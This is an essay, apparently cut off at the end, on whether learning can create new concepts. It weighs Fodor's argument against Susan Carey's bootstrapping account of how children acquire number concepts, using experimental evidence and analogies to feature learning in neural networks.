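# Layered features in neural networks and Susan Carey's bootstrapping account of new concepts

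## Fodor's argument that learning cannot add expressive power

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether learning can give a mind thoughts it could not have had before, or only selects among thoughts it could already have had. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) defended the second view from the mid-1970s on. Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, defends the first. She argues that children acquire basic concepts that nothing in their earlier thinking could express, and her main example is number. Artificial neural networks have since provided a new kind of example. A network that learns to recognise objects in photographs starts with random connections. After training, some of its parts respond to edges and lines, and others, which take their input from those parts, respond to curves. The question is whether a network that has acquired a curve detector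 can represent something it could not represent before, or whether a curve is just another combination of edges.

Much depends on what "could not" means here, and Fodor's argument gives the phrase one strict sense.

### What a stock of concepts can express

Fodor used the word "concept" to mean a mental representation that can be part of a thought. Someone with the concept DOG can think that the dog barks, or wonder whether to buy a dog. (Authors in this field write concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words and things.) A complex concept has other concepts as parts. For example, HUGE PILE OF CHOCOLATE, from Laurence and Margolis's *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002), contains HUGE, PILE and CHOCOLATE. A concept is primitive for a given mind if that mind neither defines it in terms of its other concepts nor builds it out of them.

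Operations such as AND, OR and NOT combine primitives. The compositional closure of a set of primitives is everything the operations can build from them, including combinations of combinations. Even a small set can have a large closure. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes a model of word learning whose primitives include CAUSE, GO and UP. The model can build LIFT from these, since x lifts y when x causes y to go up.

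The expressive power of a system is the range of contents it can represent. For a mind that works by combining primitives, that range is the closure of the primitives under its operations, meaning the primitives themselves and everything the operations can build from them. Only a new primitive or a new operation can widen it.

A small example shows the difference between learning within a closure and widening it. Suppose a learner has three primitive concepts, SMALL, RED and ROUND, and each either applies to an object or does not. The learner can then distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. A category includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 categories, counting the empty one and the one that contains everything. Using AND, OR and NOT, the learner can write a formula for each category.

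Now an experimenter teaches the learner the word "dax", which applies to whatever is small or red. Six of the eight kinds are daxes. The learner starts with 256 candidate meanings. The experimenter calls the first object, which is small, round and not red, a dax, and this eliminates the 128 categories that leave its kind out. Each further kind halves the list, until one category remains after all eight. A learner who starts with a preference for short formulas will guess the right answer sooner. In either case, the evidence changes how much the learner believes each hypothesis on the list but never adds a 257th. Rule and Piantadosi make the same point about statistical inference in general, that data can shift belief among hypotheses but cannot change which ones receive any belief at all.

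If the learner then uses DAX as a building block in further thoughts, the total stays at 256, because anything it can think with DAX it could already think, at greater length, with SMALL OR RED. Adding a fourth primitive that is independent of the other three, such as STRIPED, raises the number of kinds of object to 16 and the number of categories to 2^16 = 65,536. Only 256 of those categories ignore stripes, so the earlier learner could not express the other 65,280. Fodor claims that no process of learning can produce such an increase.

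(The count treats two concepts as one if they have the same members, which is coarser than real thought: TRIANGULAR and THREE-SIDED apply to the same figures. Laurence and Margolis note that nothing in Fodor's argument turns on this.)

### Three premises

Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends much of Fodor's position against Carey, laid the argument out in three premises. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, takes them over for her reply to him:

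1. All learning is the confirmation of hypotheses.
2. A learner can learn a new concept only by framing and confirming a hypothesis that constructs it, by logical means, from primitive concepts already available.
3. The concepts that single, undivided words express have no such construction. (Fodor wrote "most" of them; Carey says "all" for simplicity.)

By the first premise, learning the concept DOG means confirming a hypothesis about what it applies to. By the second, the hypothesis has to express DOG in other terms, perhaps as BARKING ANIMAL. By the third, no such attempt succeeds. A dog that never barks, for example, is still a dog. The only hypothesis that gets the content exactly right is that dogs are the things that are dogs, and a learner can frame that only by using DOG. So the learner must have the concept before learning begins. The same argument applies to nearly every other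 concept that has its own word, and the conclusion that nearly all such concepts are unlearned is called radical concept nativism. Laurence and Margolis estimate that the thesis covers at least 60,000 concepts, because an ordinary adult knows at least that many words, and that the *Oxford English Dictionary* would suggest a number closer to half a million, including CARBURETOR and MODEM.

Fodor defends the first premise by distinguishing learning a concept from acquiring it in other ways. A person might in principle acquire a concept through a blow to the head or futuristic surgery, but nobody would call that learning. In learning, experience has to bear on the concept as evidence, and Fodor thought hypothesis testing was the only process anyone had described in which it does. He had in mind a standard kind of laboratory experiment, in which the experimenter shows cards with coloured shapes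 and asks which ones are "flurg", a made-up word. Suppose it means green. The subject guesses that flurg cards are the ones with circles, fails on a red circle, and after more trials settles on green. She can now sort every card, but she could not have framed the correct guess, or registered the cards that supported it, without already having the concept GREEN. She has learned only which of her concepts goes with the new word. Fodor called this belief fixation.

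Many psychologists reject the first premise, and Fodor debated several of them at Niyogi and Snedeker's 2005 symposium, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*. Jean Mandler, who studies infants, told him that newborns have no concepts in which to frame a hypothesis. On her theory, they redescribe what they see in a simpler code made up of perhaps sixteen innate spatial elements, such as paths, containers and contact. A child's first concept of an animal is something like a thing that starts moving by itself and responds to other things at a distance. Only later does the child divide animals into dogs and cats. Fodor replied that this division also requires concepts. To notice that some animals bark, a child has to see them as barking, which requires the concept BARK. Mandler granted that the later division might involve hypothesis testing.

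Her proposal in any case reduces the stock of innate concepts without changing the set of concepts that can be built from it. Jesse Snedeker, who moderated the panel, similarly observed that even the speakers who said they rejected the argument had theories in which concepts are built from some set of primitives. They had changed the primitives, or the way of combining them, but kept the second premise, which is harder to give up than it looks.

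Other critics reject the conclusion without saying which step fails. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburetors. Patricia Churchland took the conclusion as a reason to abandon the language of thought, Fodor's hypothesis that thinking uses sentence-like internal symbols. Laurence and Margolis find both replies too quick, and they seem right, because the argument has long persisted among people who dislike its conclusion. The linguist Ray Jackendoff accepts its logic "unconditionally" and denies only the third premise, because he thinks words do express structured concepts. Carey instead grants that most word-sized concepts are primitive but denies that learners must test hypotheses or construct concepts logically.

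### The versions of 1975, 1981 and 2008

Fodor changed his argument over three decades, and critics who conflate the versions answer the wrong one. Rule and Piantadosi distinguish between them.

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argues that learning cannot add to the expressive power of thought. One of his illustrations is a learner whose thought has only the resources of propositional logic, which joins whole statements with AND, OR and NOT. This learner could not come to understand ALL by testing hypotheses. A correct hypothesis would have to say that a sentence with "all" in it is true when every object in question has some property, and the learner cannot think "every". A learner who could think it would already have the concept. Rule and Piantadosi draw a comparison with programming languages, noting that no code written in Python will let Python express something it could not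 express before.

This version leaves the number of primitives open. A mind with only a few dozen would satisfy it, even if a vast number of concepts could be built from them. It is unclear whether Fodor in 1975 counted building a new complex concept as real learning; Rule and Piantadosi find him leaning both ways within a few lines. But he firmly ruled out any gain in what the system as a whole can express. He used the same reasoning in his debate with Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who held that children build richer and richer systems of thought in stages. *Fodor and the innateness of all (basic) concepts* recounts his objection that Piaget's theory did not explain where the concepts in the child's hypotheses came from.

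In his 1981 essay "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy", Fodor allows that people may learn complex concepts. A candidate such as GREEN OR SQUARE might exist at first only as a hypothesis, closed off from memory and reasoning, and become available for general use once the evidence confirms it. But he argues that hardly any concepts expressed by single words are complex. According to Cain's *50,000 Innate Concepts*, between 1975 and 1981 Fodor came to see that BACHELOR, which does break down into UNMARRIED and MAN, is an unusual case.

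Fodor used the verb "paint" as an example of a word that is hard to define. It can't just mean "to cover with paint", because if a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, nobody has painted them. Requiring an agent to do the covering isn't enough, since someone who kicks over a bucket and soaks their own shoes has not painted the shoes. Requiring the agent to do it on purpose isn't enough either, since Michelangelo deliberately covered the Sistine ceiling with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. If the definition also requires that covering the surface be the agent's main intention, it wrongly implies that Michelangelo painted his brush, because he meant to cover its tip every time he dipped it. These definitions fail even though they are allowed to use the noun PAINT.

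Fodor also ruled out prototypes, which describe a concept by the features its members typically have. He objected that prototypes do not combine. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but nobody could work out from those two facts that the typical pet fish is a goldfish.

The evidence for the third premise is thus a record of failed definitions, plus an objection to one rival. Laurence and Margolis point out that Fodor gave no principled reason why a concept's structure would have to be a definition; he only found no serious alternative. His argument therefore doesn't cover trained networks, which compute later features from earlier ones without anyone having written a definition. Fodor was less sure of the 1981 conclusion than his reputation suggests, writing, "I am not convinced myself."

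By 2008, in *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited*, Fodor had decided that the earlier versions of his argument did not go far enough. He no longer needed the third premise, because he now held that nobody can learn even a complex concept. He had already presented this version at Niyogi and Snedeker's symposium. Learning a concept C, he said, means confirming a hypothesis about which property C expresses. To frame the hypothesis, the learner has to think about that property, and Fodor held that having C is just being able to think about it. The argument therefore applies even to concepts that have definitions. If BACHELOR just is UNMARRIED MAN, a learner who wonders whether "bachelor" means unmarried man is already thinking about unmarried men, and so already has the concept.

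Fodor thought people had missed this because psychologists equate having a concept with being able to do something, usually sorting. In his view, thinking comes first, since people sort things by thinking about them and can think about many things they cannot sort. This matters for networks because the first thing researchers establish about a curve detector is that it responds to curves and not to most other things, which is sorting. By Fodor's standard, that would not yet make the detector a concept.

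Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer the 2008 version with the case of a dancer. She has missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight figures in a set order, and tries to work it out by watching the others. Her first attempt at the sequence has mistakes. She watches again, corrects it, fills gaps, and finally sees that the only missing step is to cast up before the last turn. She is then sure of the whole sequence, but only afterwards puts it together in her mind. She had all the evidence before she had the complex concept, so she did not need the concept to weigh the evidence.

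The dancer example refutes the claim that learning a concept is impossible in principle, because one counterexample is enough. It does not refute the 1975 version of Fodor's argument, which says that learning cannot add expressive power. The dancer already knew every step, and the full sequence was one of the possible combinations of those steps, so she gained a new concept but no new expressive power. Likewise, showing that a network assembled a curve detector during training is not enough to show that the detector widens what the network can represent.

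### Triggering

If nobody learns primitive concepts, people must acquire them in some other way, since babies cannot yet think about things such as modems. Fodor called this process triggering. Learning is rational, in that the experiences that lead to a concept are also evidence about what it applies to, whereas an experience that triggers a concept merely causes it to become available. *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism* (Japola-DesVergnes, 2013) collects Fodor's remarks on triggering. A colour concept, for example, requires only working senses and the right stimulus. The stimulus might even have "an arbitrary relation" to the concept it triggers. At the symposium, Fodor used imprinting as a model. In imprinting, a young bird fixes on an early moving object as its parent.

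Fodor himself saw that if the link between trigger and concept can be arbitrary, it is hard to explain why people get DOORKNOB from meeting doorknobs and never from meeting giraffes. Hypothesis testing would explain this, since doorknobs are the best evidence about doorknobs, but his argument rules out hypothesis testing. Japola-DesVergnes replies that hypothesis testing faces the same puzzle, because one would still have to explain why seeing a doorknob prompts hypotheses about doorknobs and not about cats.

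In *Fodor's nativism*, Sterelny objects to the same point. He agrees with Fodor that people seldom acquire concepts by confirming definitions. But he argues that "triggering" is the wrong name for how people acquire most concepts expressed by single words, because the experience behind them is not arbitrary and the mind processes it first. If he is right, people can acquire concepts in a way that is neither hypothesis testing nor triggering. Carey's account of number requires this possibility, and perhaps the training of a network does too.

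At the end of his 2005 talk, Fodor also said that an unlearned concept need not be innate. In 1998 he had conceded that for RED, only the sensory apparatus must be innate, and that apparatus is not a concept. Margolis and Laurence report that by 2008 he thought there might be no innate concepts at all, and that he attributed the last step of acquisition to a biological process in the brain. Japola-DesVergnes takes the 2008 book to imply that every concept is innate, which is hard to reconcile with what Fodor said in 2005. Fodor consistently held the narrower view that whatever process produces a new primitive concept, it is not learning.

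### Networks and the Fodorian's first verdict

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds a number called its activation. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and each later layer computes its activations from the layer before. Every connection between two units has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the results along with a constant of its own, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With incoming activations of 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −3 and a constant of zero, the sum is 0.5 and so is the output. If the second activation rises to 1, the sum falls to −1 and the output is zero.

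In a convolution, the network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so a detector for vertical edges works anywhere in the image. Gradient descent is the usual training method. The weights start as small random numbers. The training program measures the error in the network's output, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, adjusts every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations (a particular weighted mixture of its units, often just one unit) that responds to some property of the input.

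Timothy Rogers and James McClelland presented a network of this general kind at the 2005 symposium. It received an item and a context, such as "canary" and "can", and learned to produce the right properties, such as flying and singing. In a second simulation, they trained it on four families of eight items each. The families shared no inputs or outputs, but the items in each family resembled one another in the same pattern. Items that played the same role in different families came to have similar activations in the middle layer. Rogers concluded that the network had learned a structure that does not reduce to the properties it started with. Snedeker first asked whether the input features still limited, in some way, the set of concepts the network could have.

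A Fodorian would first extend the argument from a network's inputs to its weights. Rule and Piantadosi lay out this reasoning, though they reject Fodor's conclusion. A network's designer chooses how many units it has and how they connect, which fixes the full range of possible weight settings. Training moves the network from one setting to another within that range but doesn't expand it. For example, a network with three yes-or-no inputs and enough units in a middle layer can compute any of the 256 possible categories under some setting of its weights. Gradient descent finds a setting for one of these categories but doesn't add a new one. By the same reasoning, the weights that make a curve detector were among the possible settings before the network received its first photograph.

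The parallel with the three-concept learner is imperfect. That learner can think each of its 256 hypotheses, whereas a network has one setting of its weights at a time and doesn't represent the others. Also, the conclusion that learning cannot add expressive power applies to the architecture, whose expressive power covers everything it could compute under some setting of its weights. The features a network has at a given moment in training are a far smaller set, and that set does grow.

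## How children build number concepts, according to Carey

Carey's reply to Fodor is a theory of what children can represent at the start of life and how they move beyond that. She presented it in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), and her *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) condenses the book into three theses. The first is that infants begin with rich conceptual representations, not only the sensory and motor ones that British empiricists such as John Locke, and later Piaget and the philosopher W. V. Quine, attributed to them. Carey argues that infants also represent objects, agents, goals, causes and the approximate number of things in a set, and that the mechanisms for identifying these are not learned. She calls the representations conceptual because nobody can define AGENT or GOAL in terms of shapes, colours and paths of motion, and because infants reason with them. For example,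 a baby who has watched crackers go into two buckets compares the contents before crawling to one of them.

Carey disagrees on this point with Mandler, who proposes that the innate elements are all spatial. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), her reply to commentators on the book, Carey grants that infants could extract the pattern common to all events in which one object bumps into another and the second moves off, but she asks what would make that pattern represent causation.

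The second thesis is that conceptual development contains discontinuities, meaning that a child's later conceptual system can express things the earlier one could not. The third is that a process Carey calls Quinian bootstrapping, after Quine, produces some of these discontinuities. The learner first learns a set of symbols through their relations to one another, then gives them their full meaning by aligning them with representations already in use. Carey agrees with the psychologist Alison Gopnik that other processes may also create new concepts.

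Fodor would have accepted the rich starting stock, but his argument rules out discontinuity. To answer it, Carey needs examples of learning that isn't hypothesis testing and that produces concepts not built from older ones. She counts a change as learning if it responds to input that a scientist can recognise as relevant evidence, whether or not the learner weighs that evidence. For example, a rat that feels sick some time after eating a new food will avoid that food from then on, responding to good evidence without considering other explanations.

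### The easy route: buntings and kangaroos

Indigo buntings are small songbirds that migrate more than 3,500 miles each spring and autumn and steer by the stars. The biologist Stephen Emlen discovered that as nestlings they register the point around which the night sky turns and store the pattern of stars that marks it. From then on they can find north at a glance, without seeing the sky move. Emlen raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a point he had chosen arbitrarily, and when they migrated, they set their course by that point. A bird that never sees the night sky as a nestling cannot learn north later, however long it watches. Natural selection could hardly have given the birds an inborn picture of the North Star, because the Earth's axis slowly shifts and the star that marks north changes over the ages, from Polaris now to Vega in the distant future.

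Carey counts learning as hypothesis testing only if the learner considers alternatives and uses evidence to choose among them. The learner of "dax" did this, but the nestling has no list of candidates. A scientist could work out which star patterns the mechanism can store, but none of them exists in the bird's mind before it sees the sky. The bird also doesn't combine older representations into a definition of north. The case doesn't look like Fodor's triggering either, because the rotation of the sky is good evidence about where north is.

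Carey concedes that the bunting's representation of north is closer to perception than to thought, because the bird uses it only to steer. Her example of a new concept is the one a person forms on first encountering a kangaroo. She takes the idea of a mechanism for learning kinds of object from several philosophers and psychologists. The mechanism responds to signs that an object's structure is no accident: a complex but regular shape, parts that serve a function, several objects sharing the same odd outline, or membership of a broader kind the person already knows, such as animal. It then creates a new mental symbol for whatever is of the same kind as that object. The person stores what the animal looked like to recognise others, but does not treat the description as a definition. The person also assumes that something hidden causes kangaroos to be as they are, and that any belief about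 them may turn out wrong, even the belief that there is such a kind, since the animal might have been a mutant raccoon. Carey says the person could not think about kangaroos at all before the encounter, so the new primitive symbol has increased the expressive power of the person's concepts.

In both examples, the learner has a role for the new representation before forming it, which Carey considers essential. The bunting's navigation system has a slot for north, and the person already expects animals to come in kinds with hidden causes and typical looks. Some commentators asked why a mechanism that averages similar patterns into a prototype doesn't count as the same kind of mechanism. Carey replied that it works equally well on faces, dogs and meaningless checkerboards, so nothing innate gives its output a meaning, whereas the bunting's star pattern means north from the moment the bird stores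 it. The same question applies to curve detectors in a trained network. The easy route is easy because the learner only has to fill an existing slot, while the hard route also requires building the slot.

### What infants can represent about number

Carey argues that children build number concepts that they can't express with the representations they start with. Her argument depends on what those initial representations are, and she identifies three systems with numerical content.

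One system represents approximate magnitudes. The brain registers the number of items in a set as a quantity, perhaps a rate of firing, that grows with that number. Whether two sets look different depends on the ratio of their sizes. *Testing the role of symbols in preschool numeracy* describes an experiment in which 6-month-olds watched pictures of 8 objects until they lost interest. A picture of 16 objects revived their interest, but a picture of 12 did not. The system also supports rough arithmetic. When five rectangles go behind a screen and five more join them, infants look longer if the screen rises to reveal five than if it reveals ten. Adults have the same system, as do rats and pigeons. But the system cannot distinguish 10 from 11, and Carey argues that because it has no symbol for exactly one, it has none for "one more".

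Another system tracks individual objects. For three crackers, an infant keeps three symbols in working memory, one per cracker. Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, describe infants who watched an experimenter hide one, two or three objects in a box and kept reaching in until they had them all. When more than three objects were hidden, the infants did much worse. Adults can track about four. Cheng and Kibbe (2025), in *What Kinds of Computations Can Young Children Perform Over Non-Symbolic Representations*, put the boundary between the two systems at about the same number. The tracking system is exact, but none of its symbols stands for a number. An infant can add a symbol when another cracker appears, or match two sets item by item to check whether they are equal. The system's numerical content lies entirely in these operations.

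The remaining system is part of language. Children understand some of the grammar of "a", "some", "all" and the plural before they turn two. Some languages also have grammatical forms for two things, and a few have them for three. These forms help children learn number words. Carey and Barner report that children whose dialect of Slovenian marks pairs learn "one" and "two" sooner than children whose dialect doesn't. But no known language has a grammatical form for exactly five.

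So none of the three can represent exactly ten, let alone 342,689,455 (Carey's example). All three together might be able to, given enough logic, but Carey admits that researchers know very little about the logic available to toddlers. She also says that evidence of some other innate representation of number would refute her account. According to Carey et al. (2017), Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel proposed one in 1978, an innate mental list of number symbols that children use to learn to count. More recently, Dehaene, Sablé-Meyer and Ciccione (2025), in *Origins of numbers*, derived exact integers from a language of thought whose primitives are repetition, concatenation and the embedding of one expression in another. If children have those primitives from the start, the integers can be composed from what they already have, and learning them adds no expressive power. Carey and Barner reply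 that nobody has yet found the innate knowledge such proposals require, and that the proposals don't explain why children take so long to learn the number words.

### From a memorised list to number words

Shortly after their second birthday, American middle-class children can recite the number words up to about "ten" while pointing to objects one by one, but they don't yet know what the words mean. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* gives the example of Emma, aged two and a half, who counts her crackers as "one, two, three". When her father asks for two, she hands him all three.

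Researchers study this with a task called Give-N. *Starting small* (Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues, 2021) used a version in which a child has ten identical toys, such as plastic strawberries, and the experimenter asks her to put a certain number on a plate. The experimenter then asks whether that is the right number and invites her to count and check. The next request is for one more if she succeeds, up to six, and one fewer if she fails. She is a "two-knower" if she gives two toys on at least two of three requests for two and doesn't also give two when asked for other numbers.

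Children pass through the levels in a fixed order. Sometime after turning two they become one-knowers. They give one object for "one" and a handful for any other number word, as if all the others meant "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and then "three" and sometimes "four". Psychologists call children at any of these levels subset-knowers, because they know the meanings of only some of the words they recite. Then, usually between three and a half and four, children begin to count out whatever number they are asked for, up to the highest number they can recite. They are now called cardinal-principle knowers, after the principle that the last word of a count gives the number of things counted. The age at which children reach each level varies a lot. In Schneider and colleagues' first sample, the two-knowers and the cardinal-principle knowers both had an average age of a little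 over three and a half.

According to Carey, the memorised list is a placeholder structure. At first, its words have only an order and a use in a routine. "One, two, three, four" means no more to the child than "a, b, c, d" would if she recited the letters while pointing at things.

Separately, the child learns the meanings of the first few words. Le Corre and Carey (2007) proposed that the child does this using the tracking system and the resources of language, without approximate magnitudes. She stores in long-term memory a model of a set with one member, and applies "one" to any set that matches it item for item. She does the same for "two" with a two-member model, and so on up to "three" or "four". The slow, word-by-word stage ends there because the tracking system has reached its limit.

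A three-knower now uses "three" both as the third word in her counting list and as the word for any set that matches her three-member model. When she counts three toy bears, she ends on "three", the same word she would have used for them without counting. The same happens with one bear and with two. Carey calls this a suspicious coincidence, and she thinks it prompts the child, perhaps unconsciously, to line up the two structures. Moving from "two" to "three" in the list corresponds to adding one individual to a set of two. From these few cases the child infers that any word in her list names a set with one more member than the word before it does. "Five" then means one more than four, and by repeating the step she reaches "seven", a number for which she has no stored model and which is too large for the tracking system to hold.

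Carey holds that SEVEN is a new primitive, meaning that the child has not defined it in terms of concepts an infant has. On her account, its meaning comes partly from its place in a structure that did not exist before. Much of the process involves no hypothesis testing. Memorising the list, for instance, is like memorising a phone number. The child probably links the two uses of "three" by simple association, because they sound the same. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes such steps as not "explainable by content", meaning that they do not follow from what the earlier representations mean. The last step is an inference, though, and Rey disputes both Carey's account of it and her claim that its result is new.

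In her earliest writings, Carey described this episode as giving children their first representations of the integers, but she now says it covers only the ten or so words in the child's list. About six months later children connect the list with approximate magnitudes, and soon afterwards they conclude that there is no highest number. It takes them until late in elementary school, or even high school, to understand division well enough to see whole numbers as a special case of fractions.

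### Evidence for a discontinuity

Much of Carey's evidence shows that a child's level on Give-N carries over to other tasks. Subset-knowers cannot estimate the size of a set whose number word is beyond their level, and they don't know which word applies after one object is added to it. Carey writes that a one-knower on one task is a one-knower on all the others, although the tasks make quite different demands on memory and attention. In *How Counting Represents Number* (2008), Sarnecka and Carey used Give-N to sort 73 children aged two to four, then gave them two new tasks. The results supported the view that only children who succeed with the higher numerals understand how counting represents number.

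Other studies test whether children could have got the meanings of number words from approximate magnitudes. Carey and Barner report that when three-knowers and four-knowers estimate sets of one to ten items, they answer accurately up to four and randomly for larger sets. In another experiment, 60 children who had recently become cardinal-principle knowers learned to pick the picture with "ten" animals over one with 3, 5, 7, 15, 20 or 30. All the children learned their own pair, but when the experimenters showed them new animals in the same numbers, they guessed. They chose the set of ten 52 per cent of the time against 20 and 50 per cent against 30, though children of that age can easily see the difference. They had evidently learned something about the particular pictures. If they had taken "ten" to mean a rough magnitude, they should have found the test easy.

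Carey also cites studies of two groups of adults who have no count list. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no counting words. Home-signers are deaf people who grew up without access to a sign language and invented their own gestures, often in societies where everyone around them counts. The studies found no sign in either group of number representations beyond the three Carey attributes to infants. This suggests that people acquire concepts of exact larger numbers by learning a count list, not simply by maturing. Carey's theory predicts that these adults could think of exactly seven if someone taught them a list, and the studies don't show otherwise.

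### Counting before understanding

Research since *The Origin of Concepts* has cast doubt on the middle of this account, but not on its beginning or end. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 cardinal-principle knowers. Many did not know which of two numbers in their own count list was greater, or that neighbouring numbers in the list always differ by one. Yet on Carey's account, children infer this second fact on the way to becoming cardinal-principle knowers.

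The usual test of this rule is the Unit Task, which Sarnecka and Carey designed. The child learns that a container holds, say, four things and watches the experimenter add one. The experimenter then asks whether there are now five or six, so a child who guesses will be right half the time. In the original study, cardinal-principle knowers were right 67 per cent of the time for sets of four and five, which was better than the subset-knowers but well below what one would expect from children who had grasped the rule.

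Schneider and colleagues extended the task to smaller numbers, using toy fish in a bowl. Among 76 children, the cardinal-principle knowers were right 70 per cent of the time and the subset-knowers 58 per cent. But the subset-knowers also scored 70 per cent when they knew the starting number, and 85 per cent when they knew the total as well. They scored 50 per cent when they didn't know the starting number. The cardinal-principle knowers were at chance when the bowl started with five fish, and in a second experiment with 73 children they were at chance for four as well.

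In the second experiment, the experimenter also played a game of saying a number and asking what comes next. Subset-knowers got only 30 per cent of these questions right, even though the numbers were no larger than five. A three-knower could typically work out that two fish and one more make three, yet could not say which word follows "two". She must be picturing the fish and naming the result without using the count list. Success on the Unit Task with small numbers is therefore poor evidence that a child has aligned the count list with the sizes of sets, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that this alignment cannot be what turns children into cardinal-principle knowers. They allow that some of the older children may have grasped the rule but failed to apply it, because the words were still new to them or the task overloaded their memory.

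Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, found that children extend the rule to all possible numbers only years after learning to count. According to Chu, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Counting to Infinity*, many American children judge by about age five and a half that numbers never end and that it is always possible to add one. Before children grasp the general rule, they may know that five and one more make six but not that twenty-five and one more make twenty-six, even though they say "twenty-five, twenty-six" when they count.

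Children are similarly late to learn that sets which match one to one have the same number. Sarnecka and Wright (2013), in *The Idea of an Exact Number*, treat this as a separate thing to learn, alongside the cardinal principle and the rule that each number is one more than the last. In a study that Carey and Barner describe, children shared 15 sweets equally among three recipients, counted one share, and then had to say how many the others had received. Most five-year-olds could answer, but four-year-olds could not, though they were old enough to be cardinal-principle knowers. Le, Schneider and Barner (2025), in *The Development of Cardinal Extension*, also found that some children who count accurately do not infer that equal sets take the same number word.

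Carey has accepted much of this. In 2014 she still wrote that children who succeed on one number task succeed on all of them. But in 2019 she and Barner reported that half of young cardinal-principle knowers cannot say that four and one more make five. They left open whether becoming a cardinal-principle knower involves any insight or only mastery of another "blind" procedure. A child who counts out seven toys on request has shown that she can sort sets, but Fodor did not accept sorting as enough for having a concept. If the procedure is blind, she may have no more of a concept of exactly seven than she had the year before.

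The order of events still fits bootstrapping fairly well, though the process takes three or four years, whereas Carey had described a single inference. Children learn the list first, and the small numbers gain their own meanings. Then children master counting as a routine, and repeated counting gives them the chance to notice how the list and the sets correspond. Training studies support this order. Carey and Barner report that when experimenters teach the "one more" rule, cardinal-principle knowers improve, while subset-knowers who began with the same score do not. Barner (2017), in *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*, departs further from Carey by denying that children learn the integers from perceptual systems at all.

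The clearest case of the sudden inference comes from Alex, an African grey parrot who had worked with the psychologist Irene Pepperberg for some 30 years. He could say how many objects were in a set, from one to six, but he had learned these words out of order ("three" and "four" first, then "two" and "five", then "one" and "six") and nobody had taught him to count. Pepperberg and Carey spent about a year teaching him names for the written numerals 7 and 8, then a few hours teaching him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. They never paired the new words with sets of seven or eight things during this training. The first time they asked him how many treats were in a set of seven, he answered correctly. On his first set of eight, he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. When he had to find the seven or eight blocks of one colour among three groups, he was right on 11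 of 12 trials.

From what Alex had learned, "seven" could have meant any number above six. Without feedback to confirm it, he took each new number word to mean one more than the last. The result shows that a learner can make the leap Carey describes from quite limited information. It is weaker evidence for her claim that the leap leads to a new concept, because nobody knows how Alex represented sets beforehand. He may already have been able to tell seven things from six or eight.

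### Weight and density

In the case of number, the later system can express more than the earlier one. Carey also describes cases in which a learner replaces one set of concepts with another, and neither set can be translated into the other. Young children, she argues, have a single concept of heaviness that covers both weight and density. They are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. No adult concept matches this one, because adults who distinguish weight from density cannot recombine them into a coherent concept. Many secondary-school students never learn to distinguish the two.

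The psychologist Carol Smith designed a course that helps children make it. Students who say that a grain of rice weighs 0 grams have to explain how 50 grains can weigh something. They also weigh a fingerprint on a sensitive balance, which suggests that the rice seemed weightless because ordinary scales weren't sensitive enough. Then they work with drawings of equal-sized boxes that contain dots. The number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots in each box for density. Twelve dots in four boxes make three per box, while twelve dots in two boxes make six. This shows students that two objects can weigh the same but differ in density.

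The placeholder here is the formula that density equals weight divided by volume. A student at the start of the course understands only that one thing equals another divided by a third. Carey accepts that density is a complex concept, which the formula defines by division. But a student can't use the definition until she has the concept of weight that appears in it, and she gets that concept from the rice and the dots.

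## Whether bootstrapping creates new concepts or presupposes them

Critics of Carey's account mostly accept her findings about children at different ages, but deny that any of them show a child becoming able to think something she couldn't think before. Some argue that the child could not make the final inference unless she already had the concepts it is meant to give her. Others argue that the child gets those concepts by combining ones she already had.

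### Possessed and manifest concepts

In *Innate and Learned* (2014), Georges Rey argues that Carey's evidence is irrelevant to whether bootstrapping increases expressive power. He calls a concept manifest if a person can use it now in thinking and acting, and says a person possesses a concept if it could become manifest. QUARK is not manifest in any infant, but an infant who might grow up to study physics possesses it. Rey treats expressive power as a matter of logic and meaning. It is what a mind could construct from its primitives, whether or not it ever does. On this view, the age at which a child starts to use SEVEN has no bearing on her expressive power.

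Carey replies that possession in this sense is empty. Anyone who has ever used a concept must have had the potential to use it, so even the most extreme opponent of innate concepts would have to agree that people possess all their concepts at birth. An indigo bunting nestling would likewise possess a representation of north for every star pattern it could store.

This shows that possession as Carey defines it is an empty notion, but Rey also needs a stricter one, which is not empty. The learner of "dax" started with SMALL, RED and ROUND. She could have built SMALL OR RED from these before she thought of it. She could not have built STRIPED, although later experience might have given it to her. "Possessed" covers both concepts, but the compositional closure of her primitives, which is everything that can be built from them, includes SMALL OR RED and not STRIPED. Carey accepts the closure as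 the measure of expressive power, provided that the child can use the primitives and operations. Their dispute about number is therefore about whether the concepts and logic a toddler can use could be combined to express exact numbers.

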